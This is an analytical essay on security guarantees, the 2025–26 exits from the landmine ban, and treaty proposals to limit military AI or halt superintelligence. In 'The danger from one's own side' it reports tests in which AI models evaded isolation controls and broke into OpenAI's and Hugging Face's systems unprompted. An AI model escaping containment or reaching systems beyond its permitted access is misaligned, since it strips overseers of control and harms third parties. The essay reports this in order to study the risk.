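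The United States then withdrew much of its protection. In 1979 it recognised the government in Beijing and removed its last troops from Taiwan, and the defence treaty ended at the start of 1980. Congress replaced the treaty with the Taiwan Relations Act, under which the United States provides Taiwan with defensive weapons and treats any use of force against it as a matter of "grave concern", but has no duty to fight.

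Taiwan secretly resumed its nuclear weapons work in the 1980s. In their 2018 history of the programme, David Albright and Andrea Stricker concluded that Taiwan wanted to be able to build a bomb within months of deciding to do so. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of the main nuclear research institute and an informant for the CIA, fled to the United States. After American officials confronted Taiwan with what they knew, its new president, Lee Teng-hui, agreed to shut down the reactor and dismantle the plutonium plant.

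Taiwan gave up its last chance of building a bomb eight years after losing its defence treaty with the United States, and received no new promise in exchange. China has not invaded in the decades since. The width of the strait, American arms and the possibility that the United States would fight have probably all helped, and for much of that time China's forces were too weak to attempt a landing. They are much stronger now, so the past peace is limited evidence that Taiwan's present protection will be enough.

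### Whether American protection is reliable

South Korea relies on extended deterrence, the threat that the United States will use its forces, including nuclear weapons, to defend an ally. This threat is harder to believe if carrying it out could lead to the destruction of an American city. Carpenter (1993), in *Staying out of Potential Nuclear Crossfires*, warned that such promises put Americans on the front line of other countries' nuclear conflicts, and named Korea and Ukraine among the most worrying. North Korea had no missiles that could reach American cities at the time, but it tested some in 2017.

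In surveys for the Chey Institute in Seoul, the share of South Koreans who expected the United States to use its nuclear deterrent to defend them, despite the danger to itself, fell from 51 percent in early 2023 to 39 percent a year later. The Asan Institute, also in Seoul, found in 2025 that 76 percent supported South Korea having its own nuclear weapons, the highest figure since it began asking in 2010.

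In a 2023 survey by the government-funded Korea Institute for National Unification, about 60 percent of South Koreans wanted nuclear weapons, but support fell below 40 percent when the questions mentioned consequences such as sanctions or the end of the American alliance. South Korean experts were also less supportive, with 34 percent of officials, scholars and other specialists in favour of building the weapons in a 2024 survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

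The United States tried to reassure South Korea in 2023 by setting up a joint group to consult on nuclear planning, and South Korea restated its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But in January 2026 the American defence strategy gave South Korea the main responsibility for deterring North Korea, with more limited American support. President Lee Jae-myung opposes building nuclear weapons, but his successors would find that position much harder to defend if American troops left.

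Ukraine's supporters are having a similar argument about what should protect it after the war. One proposal is NATO membership, which would bring Ukraine under extended deterrence. Lawfare notes that some observers doubt that this deterrence is credible. Defense Priorities (2023), an American research group that favours fewer commitments abroad, argued that Russia would not believe an American promise to fight for Ukraine, because the United States had refused to fight for it during the invasion. The group conceded that even a doubtful guarantee might deter Russia somewhat, since testing it would be so risky, but feared that it would also encourage Ukraine to take dangerous decisions.

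Ukraine's experience is a reason to be cautious about security promises, but not to treat them all as worthless. Russia has attacked Ukraine and Georgia, neither of which had a guarantee, but has not invaded any NATO member. This may be partly because Russia cares more about Ukraine than about Estonia. Still, for a country that has to give up a weapon, the difference between a guarantee and an assurance could decide whether it survives.

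### What decided the outcomes

| State | What it gave up | Could it have used it? | Protection afterwards | Invasion since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Warheads and missiles | Not without months of work | Assurances, no foreign troops | Yes, in 2014 and 2022 |
| South Korea | A programme to build a bomb | No, it had no bomb | Defence treaty and American troops | No |
| Taiwan | A programme to build a bomb | No, it had no bomb | American arms, no promise to fight | No |

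None of the three had a nuclear weapon it could fire when it gave in to pressure to disarm. Disarming was less dangerous in the short run because none of them lost a working deterrent, but each lost the chance to have one later. That chance would have been worth most to Ukraine, which was closest to having a large arsenal and ended up with a very weak substitute.

The strength of each country's alternative protection mattered more than the disarmament itself. South Korea had American protection before it gave up its programme and kept it afterwards. Ukraine received a written promise from Russia, the country it feared most, with no penalty for breaking it. Taiwan's protection falls between these two, and its people have reason to worry that their safety depends on what an American president decides during a crisis.

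No court could have forced any of the protectors to keep their promises. A promise is easier to trust when the protector would lose something by breaking it, as the United States would if North Korea killed its troops. The order in which the two sides act also matters. Russia delivered reactor fuel while Ukraine was still sending warheads, so Ukraine could have stopped the shipments if the fuel had not come. Ukraine had no such leverage over the promise to respect its borders, which had to last long after the warheads were gone.

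These three cases count against the belief that a threatened state always suffers for giving up a decisive weapon, though they cannot prove a rule, especially since the adversaries were so different. They also show why a government should ask for protection that is already working before it disarms.

### Why AI is an imperfect comparison

Military AI is a range of tools rather than one decisive weapon, and it would be harder to verify that a state had given it up. Inspectors could count Ukraine's 176 missiles and watch workers destroy the silos. They could not do the same with targeting software, because armies can copy it in seconds and install it in drones that look exactly like remotely piloted ones. Either a threatened state or its enemy could claim to have given up the software and keep a copy.

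Military AI is also much quicker to rebuild than a nuclear arsenal. Ukraine would have needed years and billions of dollars to make new warheads, while a guidance module for a small drone costs less than $100. A threatened state that had accepted a limit on such drones could restore them fairly quickly if its protectors failed it, provided it had kept its engineers, its data and a supply of chips. Accepting the limit is therefore less risky than what Ukraine did. But the speed of rebuilding also makes cheating easier, and a state under sudden attack might not have even a few weeks to rebuild.

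Another difference is that nuclear weapons are meant to prevent an attack by threatening devastating retaliation, while most military AI helps an army see, navigate, shoot down drones or hit targets once fighting has begun. A promise to defend a country could make up for its loss of military AI, but so could more practical help. Taiwan, for example, could receive extra missiles and sea mines, and check that they had arrived and worked before it gave up its autonomous drones.

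## Leaving the landmine ban

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or catches a tripwire. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left it between December 2025 and February 2026 because of the danger from Russia. They had joined in calmer years, so their withdrawal is good evidence of what could happen to limits on military AI once a country that accepted them feels threatened. Mines are also related to military AI, since the ICRC counts them as autonomous weapons.

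### How five countries left

Members of the convention may not use, make, buy, store or transfer anti-personnel mines, and must destroy their stocks. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) counted 166 members, including the five that were then leaving. Russia, China and the United States never joined. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), Poland was the last of the five to leave.

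| State | Joined | Gave notice | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the treaty on cluster munitions. It gave notice in September 2024 and left on 6 March 2025. The other four had never joined that treaty.

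Poland told the United Nations in 2025 that it was leaving the landmine ban because Russia's war against Ukraine had eroded the foundations of European security, and because it needed effective defences "in a drastically altered strategic environment". It also promised to keep minimising harm to civilians. A Polish deputy defence minister had earlier said that his country had "no choice", Kyiv Post reported.

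The governments' other reason was that Russia had never accepted the ban. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Security vs. Norms* describes how one side may gain a tactical advantage from weapons that the other has given up. But Russia was already outside the convention when each of the five joined, and Finland and Poland joined four years after Russia's war with Georgia. The five governments accepted Russia's absence while an attack seemed unlikely, and decided to leave because they came to see the danger as greater.

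Leaving did these states little diplomatic harm. The Monitor described other treaty members' public reaction as relatively muted, and Amnesty International complained in *The ghost of a century past* that the European Union, which pays for mine clearance abroad, would not condemn its own members for leaving.

### Article 20 and Ukraine's suspension

Article 20 of the convention lets any member withdraw if it explains its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council. The withdrawal takes effect six months later. But if the country is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it stays bound until the conflict is over. The five could leave because they were at peace, but Ukraine was at war and stayed bound.

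Ukraine joined the Ottawa Convention in 2006. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025. The Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025) called this the first refusal of the convention's duties during an ongoing armed conflict. Ukraine then chose to suspend the convention instead, and Babel, a Ukrainian news site, reported that 299 members of parliament voted for a suspension lasting until Russia's aggression had completely stopped.

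Ukraine's foreign ministry argued that Russia's mass use of mines had given "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor" and restricted Ukraine's right of self-defence, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025). The ministry added that nobody could have foreseen these circumstances when Ukraine joined the convention. Ukraine was relying on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which can release a state from a treaty after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances.

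Lawyers have found faults in this argument. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) points out that the mine ban applies "under any circumstances", and argues that Article 62 does not cover armed conflict. Norwegian People's Aid's *Ukraine remains bound by its obligations under the Anti-personnel Mine Ban Convention* adds that the drafters deliberately left out exceptions. Article 20 seems to settle whether the situation was foreseen, since its drafters plainly expected that a member at war might want to leave.

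Human Rights Watch (2025) reported formal objections from Austria, Belgium, Norway and Switzerland, and Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* also lists New Zealand and Colombia. According to Responsible Statecraft, the UN's disarmament chief told the members to settle the matter among themselves. Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* reports that, at their December 2025 meeting, the members concluded that the convention does not permit suspension and asked Ukraine to keep working within it.

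The members won the legal argument but could not enforce the ban. The United States had already announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, before Ukraine claimed to have suspended the ban. The Monitor also found growing signs that Ukraine was using such mines, but could not determine the scale.

Ukraine's legal case is weak, but its complaint about fairness is harder to dismiss. Ukraine stayed in the treaty after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and the fighting that followed in eastern Ukraine has probably barred it from leaving ever since. Poland and the others could leave because nobody had attacked them yet.

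### What minefields are worth

Before states agreed on the ban, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned a study of 26 conflicts since 1940, written by a retired British brigadier. The 1996 study, which dozens of other officers endorsed, concluded that anti-personnel mines had rarely, if ever, decided a campaign, and that their limited military value did not justify the harm to civilians. The ICRC was campaigning for a ban at the time, so it had a stake in the answer.

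The fighting in Ukraine suggests that minefields as a whole are more valuable than the study implies. In the summer of 2023, Ukraine attacked Russian lines in the south with Western tanks and soon lost many vehicles in minefields. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute reported that Russian engineers had deepened their minefields from 120 metres to as much as 500. Ukrainian engineers often had to clear paths on foot under artillery and drone fire, and the offensive stalled far short of its goals.

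This is strong evidence for minefields covered by other weapons, but much weaker evidence for anti-personnel mines alone. Russia mixed anti-personnel mines with anti-vehicle mines, which stopped the tanks. The anti-personnel mines made it more dangerous to clear a path by hand.

Some claims about how much Ukraine's own mines helped are doubtful. UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, quotes the Polish politician Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska as saying that Ukraine used almost three million anti-personnel mines at the start of the invasion and significantly delayed the Russians. Her figure is close to the number Ukraine still had in storage from Soviet times, and it does not fit the Monitor's findings. Minefields may well have slowed Russian troops, but her figure is poor evidence that anti-personnel mines were responsible.

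The convention still allows a threatened state to use some substitutes, including anti-vehicle mines, even those with devices that explode if someone tries to remove them, and charges that a soldier sets off on seeing the enemy. Together these can block roads and make clearance dangerous. They do much less against small groups of infantry crossing unwatched woods or fields, which is how Russia now often attacks.

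Drones can attack those groups, but fog can blind a drone's camera, and most drones need a crew. A mine doesn't need good weather or an operator, so it is most useful to a country with a long border and few soldiers. This gives Finland, with 5.6 million people and about 1,300 kilometres of border with Russia, a better case than most countries for leaving the ban, and the same reasoning supports autonomous drones.

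### Who gets hurt

Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. About 84 percent were civilians, and half of the civilians were children, according to The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). B.T.'s *Antallet af ofre for landminer er det højeste i fem år* (2026) reports that 1,955 people died and that the share of children covers only victims whose age was known.

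These totals overstate the harm from the weapons the five countries want, because they include anti-vehicle mines, homemade mines and unexploded shells. In 2024, factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 of the 6,279 recorded casualties, about a quarter. Half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, where years of civil war have left unmapped mines and unexploded weapons. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) lists 275 casualties for Ukraine.

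Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the 2025 total to new use, production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines. The five withdrawals can hardly have affected that total, because the first took effect four days before the year ended. Any effect on other countries' behaviour would appear later.

Finland's army expects to avoid most of the harm. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, its inspector of engineers, said in Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) that Finland will know where its mines are after a war and be able to clear them. This is plausible for mines that soldiers bury and map, but less so if the records are lost or the enemy takes the ground. Finland also has reason to consider mines laid by other armies. Most of its past mine accidents happened after the Second World War in Lapland, where retreating German troops, its former allies, had laid mines.

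Clearing mines can take decades even in a country at peace. Croatia's war ended in 1995, and its clearance was due to finish in 2026, according to Ukranews' *Ukraine Calls for Reforming the Ottawa Convention*. Until clearance is finished, farmers and children would face most of the danger, and most of them would be the defending country's own. A government that lays mines at home is therefore weighing one danger to its people against another, whereas Israel's targeting software mainly endangered Palestinians.

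### Why Norway stayed

Seven countries that joined the convention share a land border with Russia and regard it as a threat. Five have left, Ukraine claims to have suspended its membership, and only Norway has tried to do neither. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, told Reuters in April 2025 that weakening the commitment to the ban would reduce the stigma attached to mines and make it easier for warring groups elsewhere to use them. He regretted Finland's decision to leave.

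Norway's decision to stay in the convention shows that a government can fear Russia and still keep the ban. It is weaker evidence that Finland or the Baltic states could safely have stayed, because Norway's border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the thinly populated Arctic. An invasion there would still be serious, but Norway has much less border to defend with mines. Leaving would also have damaged Norway's reputation more, because it hosted the talks that produced the convention's text.

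### What the five have done since

Finland plans to buy a million mines from Finnish manufacturers for about €100 million. Some would be tripwire mines fixed to trees, and others would explode underfoot. Mikkonen said that the army would lay no live mines in peacetime and that stored mines can last more than 50 years. Finland destroyed its old stock after joining the convention, and it now has few foreign suppliers because most of its partners are still members.

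Production is due to start in 2028, so Finland will have been free to own mines for about two years before the first ones are made. RBC-Ukraine reported in late 2025 that both Finland and Lithuania planned to resume production in 2026.

Poland is moving faster. ThePrint, an Indian news site, carried a Reuters report that the state-owned company Belma was preparing for Polish demand of five to six million mines of all types. RBC-Ukraine put Belma's output at about 100,000 mines a year, rising to as many as 1.2 million in 2026. At the higher rate, meeting that demand would take four to five years.

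Those numbers are less excessive than they sound. Russian forces used about 1,500 mines per square kilometre of front, according to Polskie Radio. At that density, a belt one kilometre deep along 800 kilometres of border would need 1.2 million mines.

Poland intends to keep mine stockpiles as part of its border fortifications. Kyiv Post's *Poland Exits Landmine Ban Treaty, Plans to Deploy Mines Along Eastern Border* reports that Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the country would soon be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours. But he said this after watching a demonstration of an uncrewed vehicle that lays anti-tank mines, which Poland could have used without leaving the convention.

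The five are still bound by a CCW protocol that requires armies to fence, mark and watch minefields, or to use mines that destroy or disable themselves. Russia is bound by it too, but Russian mines have still ended up in Ukrainian farmland. Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* doubts that unwritten customary law would still hold Finland or Lithuania to the full ban.

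### Designing limits on military AI that can survive danger

A government that joins a ban on some autonomous weapons in peacetime may leave once it fears an attack. Four of the five countries leaving the landmine ban, all except Finland, had already abstained in a 2024 General Assembly vote on autonomous weapons. Treaty drafters could try to keep such countries in by writing terms that allow for this danger from the start.

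Treaties usually include an exit clause, which makes joining less risky. But the limits may then disappear just before a war, when other members most need them. The right length of notice depends on the weapon. Six months made little difference to Finland, which needs years to start making mines. The same period would matter much more for drone guidance, because a soldier can fit a cheap module quickly, so the notice period could be the longest part of the wait to use it.

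Article 20 blocks withdrawal during a war, which is meant to protect civilians when they are in the most danger. But it also gives a threatened state a reason to leave early, because waiting until it is attacked would be too late. As a result, some states that would never have been attacked will leave the treaty for good.

A wartime exception would remove that reason to leave. Suppose each threatened member has a one-in-ten chance of being attacked over the next decade (an invented figure). If all of them stayed because of the exception, about one in ten would use it. Under Article 20, all of them have a reason to leave. But with the exception, the treaty would no longer restrain an attacked country during the war. Members would also need a way to reject false claims of self-defence, such as Russia's.

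An exception also does little for a country that has destroyed its weapons and closed the factories, so the treaty would have to limit only the weapons' use. Rivals would then have to trust that the weapons were staying in storage.

Reciprocity conditions go back at least to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons. Many states joined on condition that it would not bind them against non-members or against an enemy that used such weapons first. Germany and Britain both held large stocks of gas in the Second World War but did not use it on each other's troops. Fear of retaliation probably restrained them more than the protocol did, and each side had to keep its gas to maintain that threat. Iraq, also a member, later used gas against Iran, which could not retaliate in kind on a similar scale.

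A reciprocity condition has to account for allies, because wars often involve them. The Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare applied only if every country in a war had joined, so a single non-member could release all the others. A condition that depended only on whether the neighbouring state had joined could leave a country bound while a non-member attacked it from that neighbour's territory. Belarus belongs to the landmine convention, but Russia does not, and Russian troops invaded Ukraine from Belarus in 2022. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have to let Poland respond to Russian forces in Belarus even if Belarus had joined.

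A milder version lets members loosen their limits in response to a rival's behaviour. The London Naval Treaty of 1936 restricted the size of battleships but allowed its members to build larger ones if a non-member did. When Japan refused to say what it was building, Britain, France and the United States raised their limit in 1938. The rule kept some restraint in place, but it also allowed a larger build-up on suspicion alone. That danger would be greater with drone software, which is much harder to observe than a shipyard.

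Drafters could also put the basic limits and the stricter bans in separate agreements. A country that left a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would then still have to limit where and for how long its other autonomous weapons operated, just as the five countries still have to fence and mark their minefields. But leaving the ban would look more respectable, so more governments might do it.

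## Proposals to halt advanced AI

Advanced general-purpose AI could one day design weapons, break into an enemy's networks and plan whole campaigns. It may become the most powerful military technology, and some proposals would stop every state from building it. A threatened state could object that it needs the technology to defend itself, but it also has a reason to agree to a halt, because a system that escaped its makers' control would also endanger the people of the state that built it.

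### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a full draft treaty for a halt, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and each could veto its decisions.

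Developers train an AI model by running huge numbers of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. More operations generally produce a more capable model, so the draft limits their number:

| Operations used to train a new model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the training |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The ban on further training of existing models starts at 10²³ operations, but anyone could keep using those models as they are. The limits are strict, given that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025.

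Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are. Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a smaller hidden group would be of little use for banned training. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards. It would also restrict research into ways of training the same model with fewer chips.

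The draft agreement does not ban military AI as such. Armies could run existing models and train small ones, and the draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive military data centres. The agreement's harshest article, on enforcement, applies when a member has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence. As a last resort, that member could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities, even in a country that never joined.

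### The limits that OpenAI proposed

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, makes a looser proposal. Its signatories, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Development would therefore stop only where safety work had fallen behind.

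OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, sees drawbacks in this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he notes that the score does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code. A company could therefore keep its score within a limit while using reinforcement learning to make its model much better at hacking.

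The proposal also omits most of what a threatened state would want to know. Constantin points out that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It concerns companies rather than states, although OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had called for international standards in September. If only American companies accepted the limits, the restriction would be unilateral from Taiwan's point of view. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

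### Relying on the threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to restrain one another without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. If one state came close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, they argue, its rivals would sabotage the project, probably by hacking at first and perhaps later by bombing data centres. Because every state would expect this, none would try to build such an AI. The three call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and stress that they are describing what may soon exist, not advocating attacks.

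The draft agreement also ultimately depends on the threat of force, but it sets a written limit and provides inspectors to check that members comply. Under sabotage deterrence, each government would have to judge from its own intelligence whether a rival had gone too far, and a mistake could start a war.

Israel is one of the few threatened states that could make such a threat itself. It reportedly worked with the United States on Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Taiwan could instead be a target, because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. If China thought it was losing the race, it might be more tempted to attack Taiwan's factories than data centres in the United States. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends making more AI chips in the United States in case China invades Taiwan. This is sensible for the Americans, but it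 would remove one of their reasons to defend the island.

### What four threatened states would give up

All three proposals would leave narrow military tools largely unrestricted. Suppose a vehicle-recognition program needs 100 billion operations to process an image and three times as many to train on one. Training it on Ukraine's five million labelled battlefield images 100 times each would take about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1.5 percent of the level at which the draft agreement's oversight begins. Drone guidance, interceptors, navigation and most targeting software would therefore remain legal, and a halt would restrict almost none of the weapons under discussion in Geneva.

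| State | Draft agreement | OpenAI's limits | Sabotage deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Loses access to stronger future models | Might get stronger American models later | Loses nothing directly |
| Taiwan | Also loses much control over its chip industry | Might get stronger American models later | Its chip factories could become targets |
| Israel | Also loses secrecy for large military training runs | Might get stronger American models later | Could take part in sabotage |
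| South Korea | Also loses the right to train its own large models | Bound only if its companies agree | Large data centres could become targets |

The draft's rules on chips could cause Ukraine more trouble than its limits on training. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex. Read literally, the main text covers the small computers that guide drones. Members would have to announce every transfer of such chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval, except in emergencies. Enough of these computers stored together could also count as a data centre, because the limit of 16 H100s applies to combined memory too. If each drone computer had 8 gigabytes, 161 of them would exceed it. A final text should exempt chips this small.

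The same rules could help Ukraine if Russia stayed out of the agreement. Members, including China, would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, so Russia would find it harder to buy computers like the one in the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

Taiwan would lose the most. Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections without being a member, as it already does for its nuclear reactors. But any sale of chip-making machines to Taiwan would need the consent of both the United States and China, so Beijing could slowly weaken the island's most important industry by withholding consent. The two countries could also cap chip production. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, then remove or disable its covered chips and advanced chip-making equipment. If the same terms applied to Taiwan, leaving would ruin its economy.

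South Korea builds more of its own AI than the other three. The electronics group LG reported using about 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model it released in 2024, slightly more than the draft would allow. Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the three main makers of the memory that AI chips need, are also South Korean, and inspectors would monitor their factories.

Israel's army relies heavily on foreign models. The Associated Press reported in early 2025 that the army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had risen steeply after October 2023. This dependence is already risky, since Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit later that year. Israeli intelligence has also trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations, according to The Guardian. To train a similar model with more than 10²² operations, Israel would have to give inspectors supervised access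 to all the training data and get written approval from a Chinese inspector, which it would almost certainly refuse to do.

The largest loss for Taiwan and South Korea might be indirect, because both depend on American power to deter an attack. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up the American lead in AI, so the two countries would lose whatever protection that lead provides. That protection may be small if the lead is only about six months, but nobody has measured how far the lead deters China or North Korea.

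### The danger from one's own side

Supporters of a halt argue that advanced AI, unlike drones or tanks, could pursue its own goals and kill the people it was meant to defend. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI could outperform people at every task. Altman and Brockman wrote that even if an AI's goals matched its makers' perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

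Some direct evidence shows that developers can temporarily lose control of their systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes cybersecurity tests, run with reduced safeguards, in which the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. The harm fell far short of extinction, but an army could not solve the problem by removing the models' skill at breaking into networks, because it would want that skill.

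Whether a halt would serve Taiwan, which has 23 million people, depends on how dangerous advanced AI is. Suppose, using invented figures, that an American lead in advanced AI would reduce the chance of a Chinese invasion over the next decade by ten percentage points, and that an invasion would kill 500,000 Taiwanese. The lead would save 50,000 lives on average. If the race to build this AI carried a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, it would kill 230,000 Taiwanese on average. On these figures, Taiwan should prefer a halt by both sides unless the chance of extinction were below about 0.2 percent.

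A halt by the United States alone would be much less attractive. If China kept building and the chance of extinction fell only from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, the halt would save 46,000 expected lives in Taiwan but lose 50,000. The danger from a country's own AI is therefore a strong argument for a halt the rival also observes, but often a weak one for stopping alone. People who put the chance of extinction far below 0.2 percent will not accept even a mutual halt on these grounds.

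### Why rivals might race anyway

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the precipice*, a model of how competition could lead sensible people to build a dangerous AI. It works like this:

1. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
2. Safety slows a team down. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
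3. The chance of a disaster that ruins everyone is 1 minus the winner's safety level.
4. Each team also has a level of hostility. At 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster. At 0, it does not mind who wins.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.6, each knows the other's capability, and hostility is 1. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.3. B could beat that with a safety level of 0.29, and would do so because it prefers a 29 percent chance of a safe victory to losing. To be sure of winning, A has to cut its safety level to 0.2. Its score is then 0.6, which B cannot beat even with no safety, so A wins but with an 80 percent chance of disaster.

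If hostility is only 0.5, a safe win by A is worth half as much to B as its own victory, so B has less reason to gamble. A can then maintain a safety level of 0.4. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by hostility, up to a maximum of 1.

| Hostility | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.2 | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 20% |
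| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

In the model, a country that expects a rival's victory to mean conquest has a hostility close to 1. This implies that the race is most dangerous for the people most threatened by a rival's AI. Adding competitors can raise the risk. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and hostility is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five, because the leader's average lead shrinks.

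These percentages are based on the assumptions that every gain in safety slows a team by an equal amount and that the first team to finish wins everything, so they are not forecasts. In practice, some safety work makes a system more useful, and a lead may be temporary. The model also leaves out the possibility of an agreement between the teams.

Armstrong and his colleagues found that teams tend to take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, which is relevant to OpenAI's proposal. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how well their models predict text. Disclosing their progress without agreeing on limits might make a close race more dangerous.

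### How much a cheat could gain

The main objection to a halt is that a rival could cheat and gain a decisive lead. A state that broke a ban on autonomous drones might win some battles before the other side caught up, but if it secretly built superintelligence, there might be no time to catch up. A threatened state therefore needs much more confidence in an agreement to halt superintelligence than in one banning drones.

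The danger depends on how many chips a cheat could hide. In the table below, the times to reach 10²⁴ operations and the chances of detection come from Scher and colleagues. The last column extends their figures to a model a thousand times above the limit, probably close to the largest anyone has trained.

| Hidden chips, in H100s | Chance that other states find them | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
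|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | High | About 3 hours | About 4 months |
| 10,000 | Fairly high | About 1 day | About 3 years |
| 1,000 | Uncertain | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Low | About 4 months | 320 years |

A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as a small city and gives off a lot of heat. A group of 1,000 chips could easily escape notice, but it could not produce one of today's largest models in any useful time. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so a cheat could get enough chips. It would still have to bring tens of thousands of them together or learn to train one model across many small sites, so the draft also bans research on that kind of training.

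Secret research is harder to stop. The number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. If a hidden team kept up that pace for five years, it would need 243 times fewer operations, and the 32 years in the table would shrink to 48 days. The draft relies on spies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers to catch such a team. These methods sometimes work, but a government that feared for its survival would be unwise to count on them for decades.

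Existing models are another weak point. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that these models did not seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement is quickly becoming outdated. In September 2026 OpenAI listed an automated AI researcher among the things it was working to build. If models can do the research, inspectors will have to check how people use existing models in data centres, as well as whether anyone is training new ones.

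The draft's voting rules also favour its two leading states. A surprise inspection would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block one on its own territory, while Taiwan could not. Both states would still have their satellites and spies, and each would have a reason not to cheat if it believed that superintelligence might kill its own people. A halt's survival would depend heavily on whether leaders in Beijing and Washington kept believing this.

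### What inspections would expose

Inspections that could catch a state cheating might also help a rival attack it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspectors have to see enough to be sure a state is complying, but not so much that its rival learns how to defeat it. Where no level of inspection meets both conditions, states go on arming even if they would all prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

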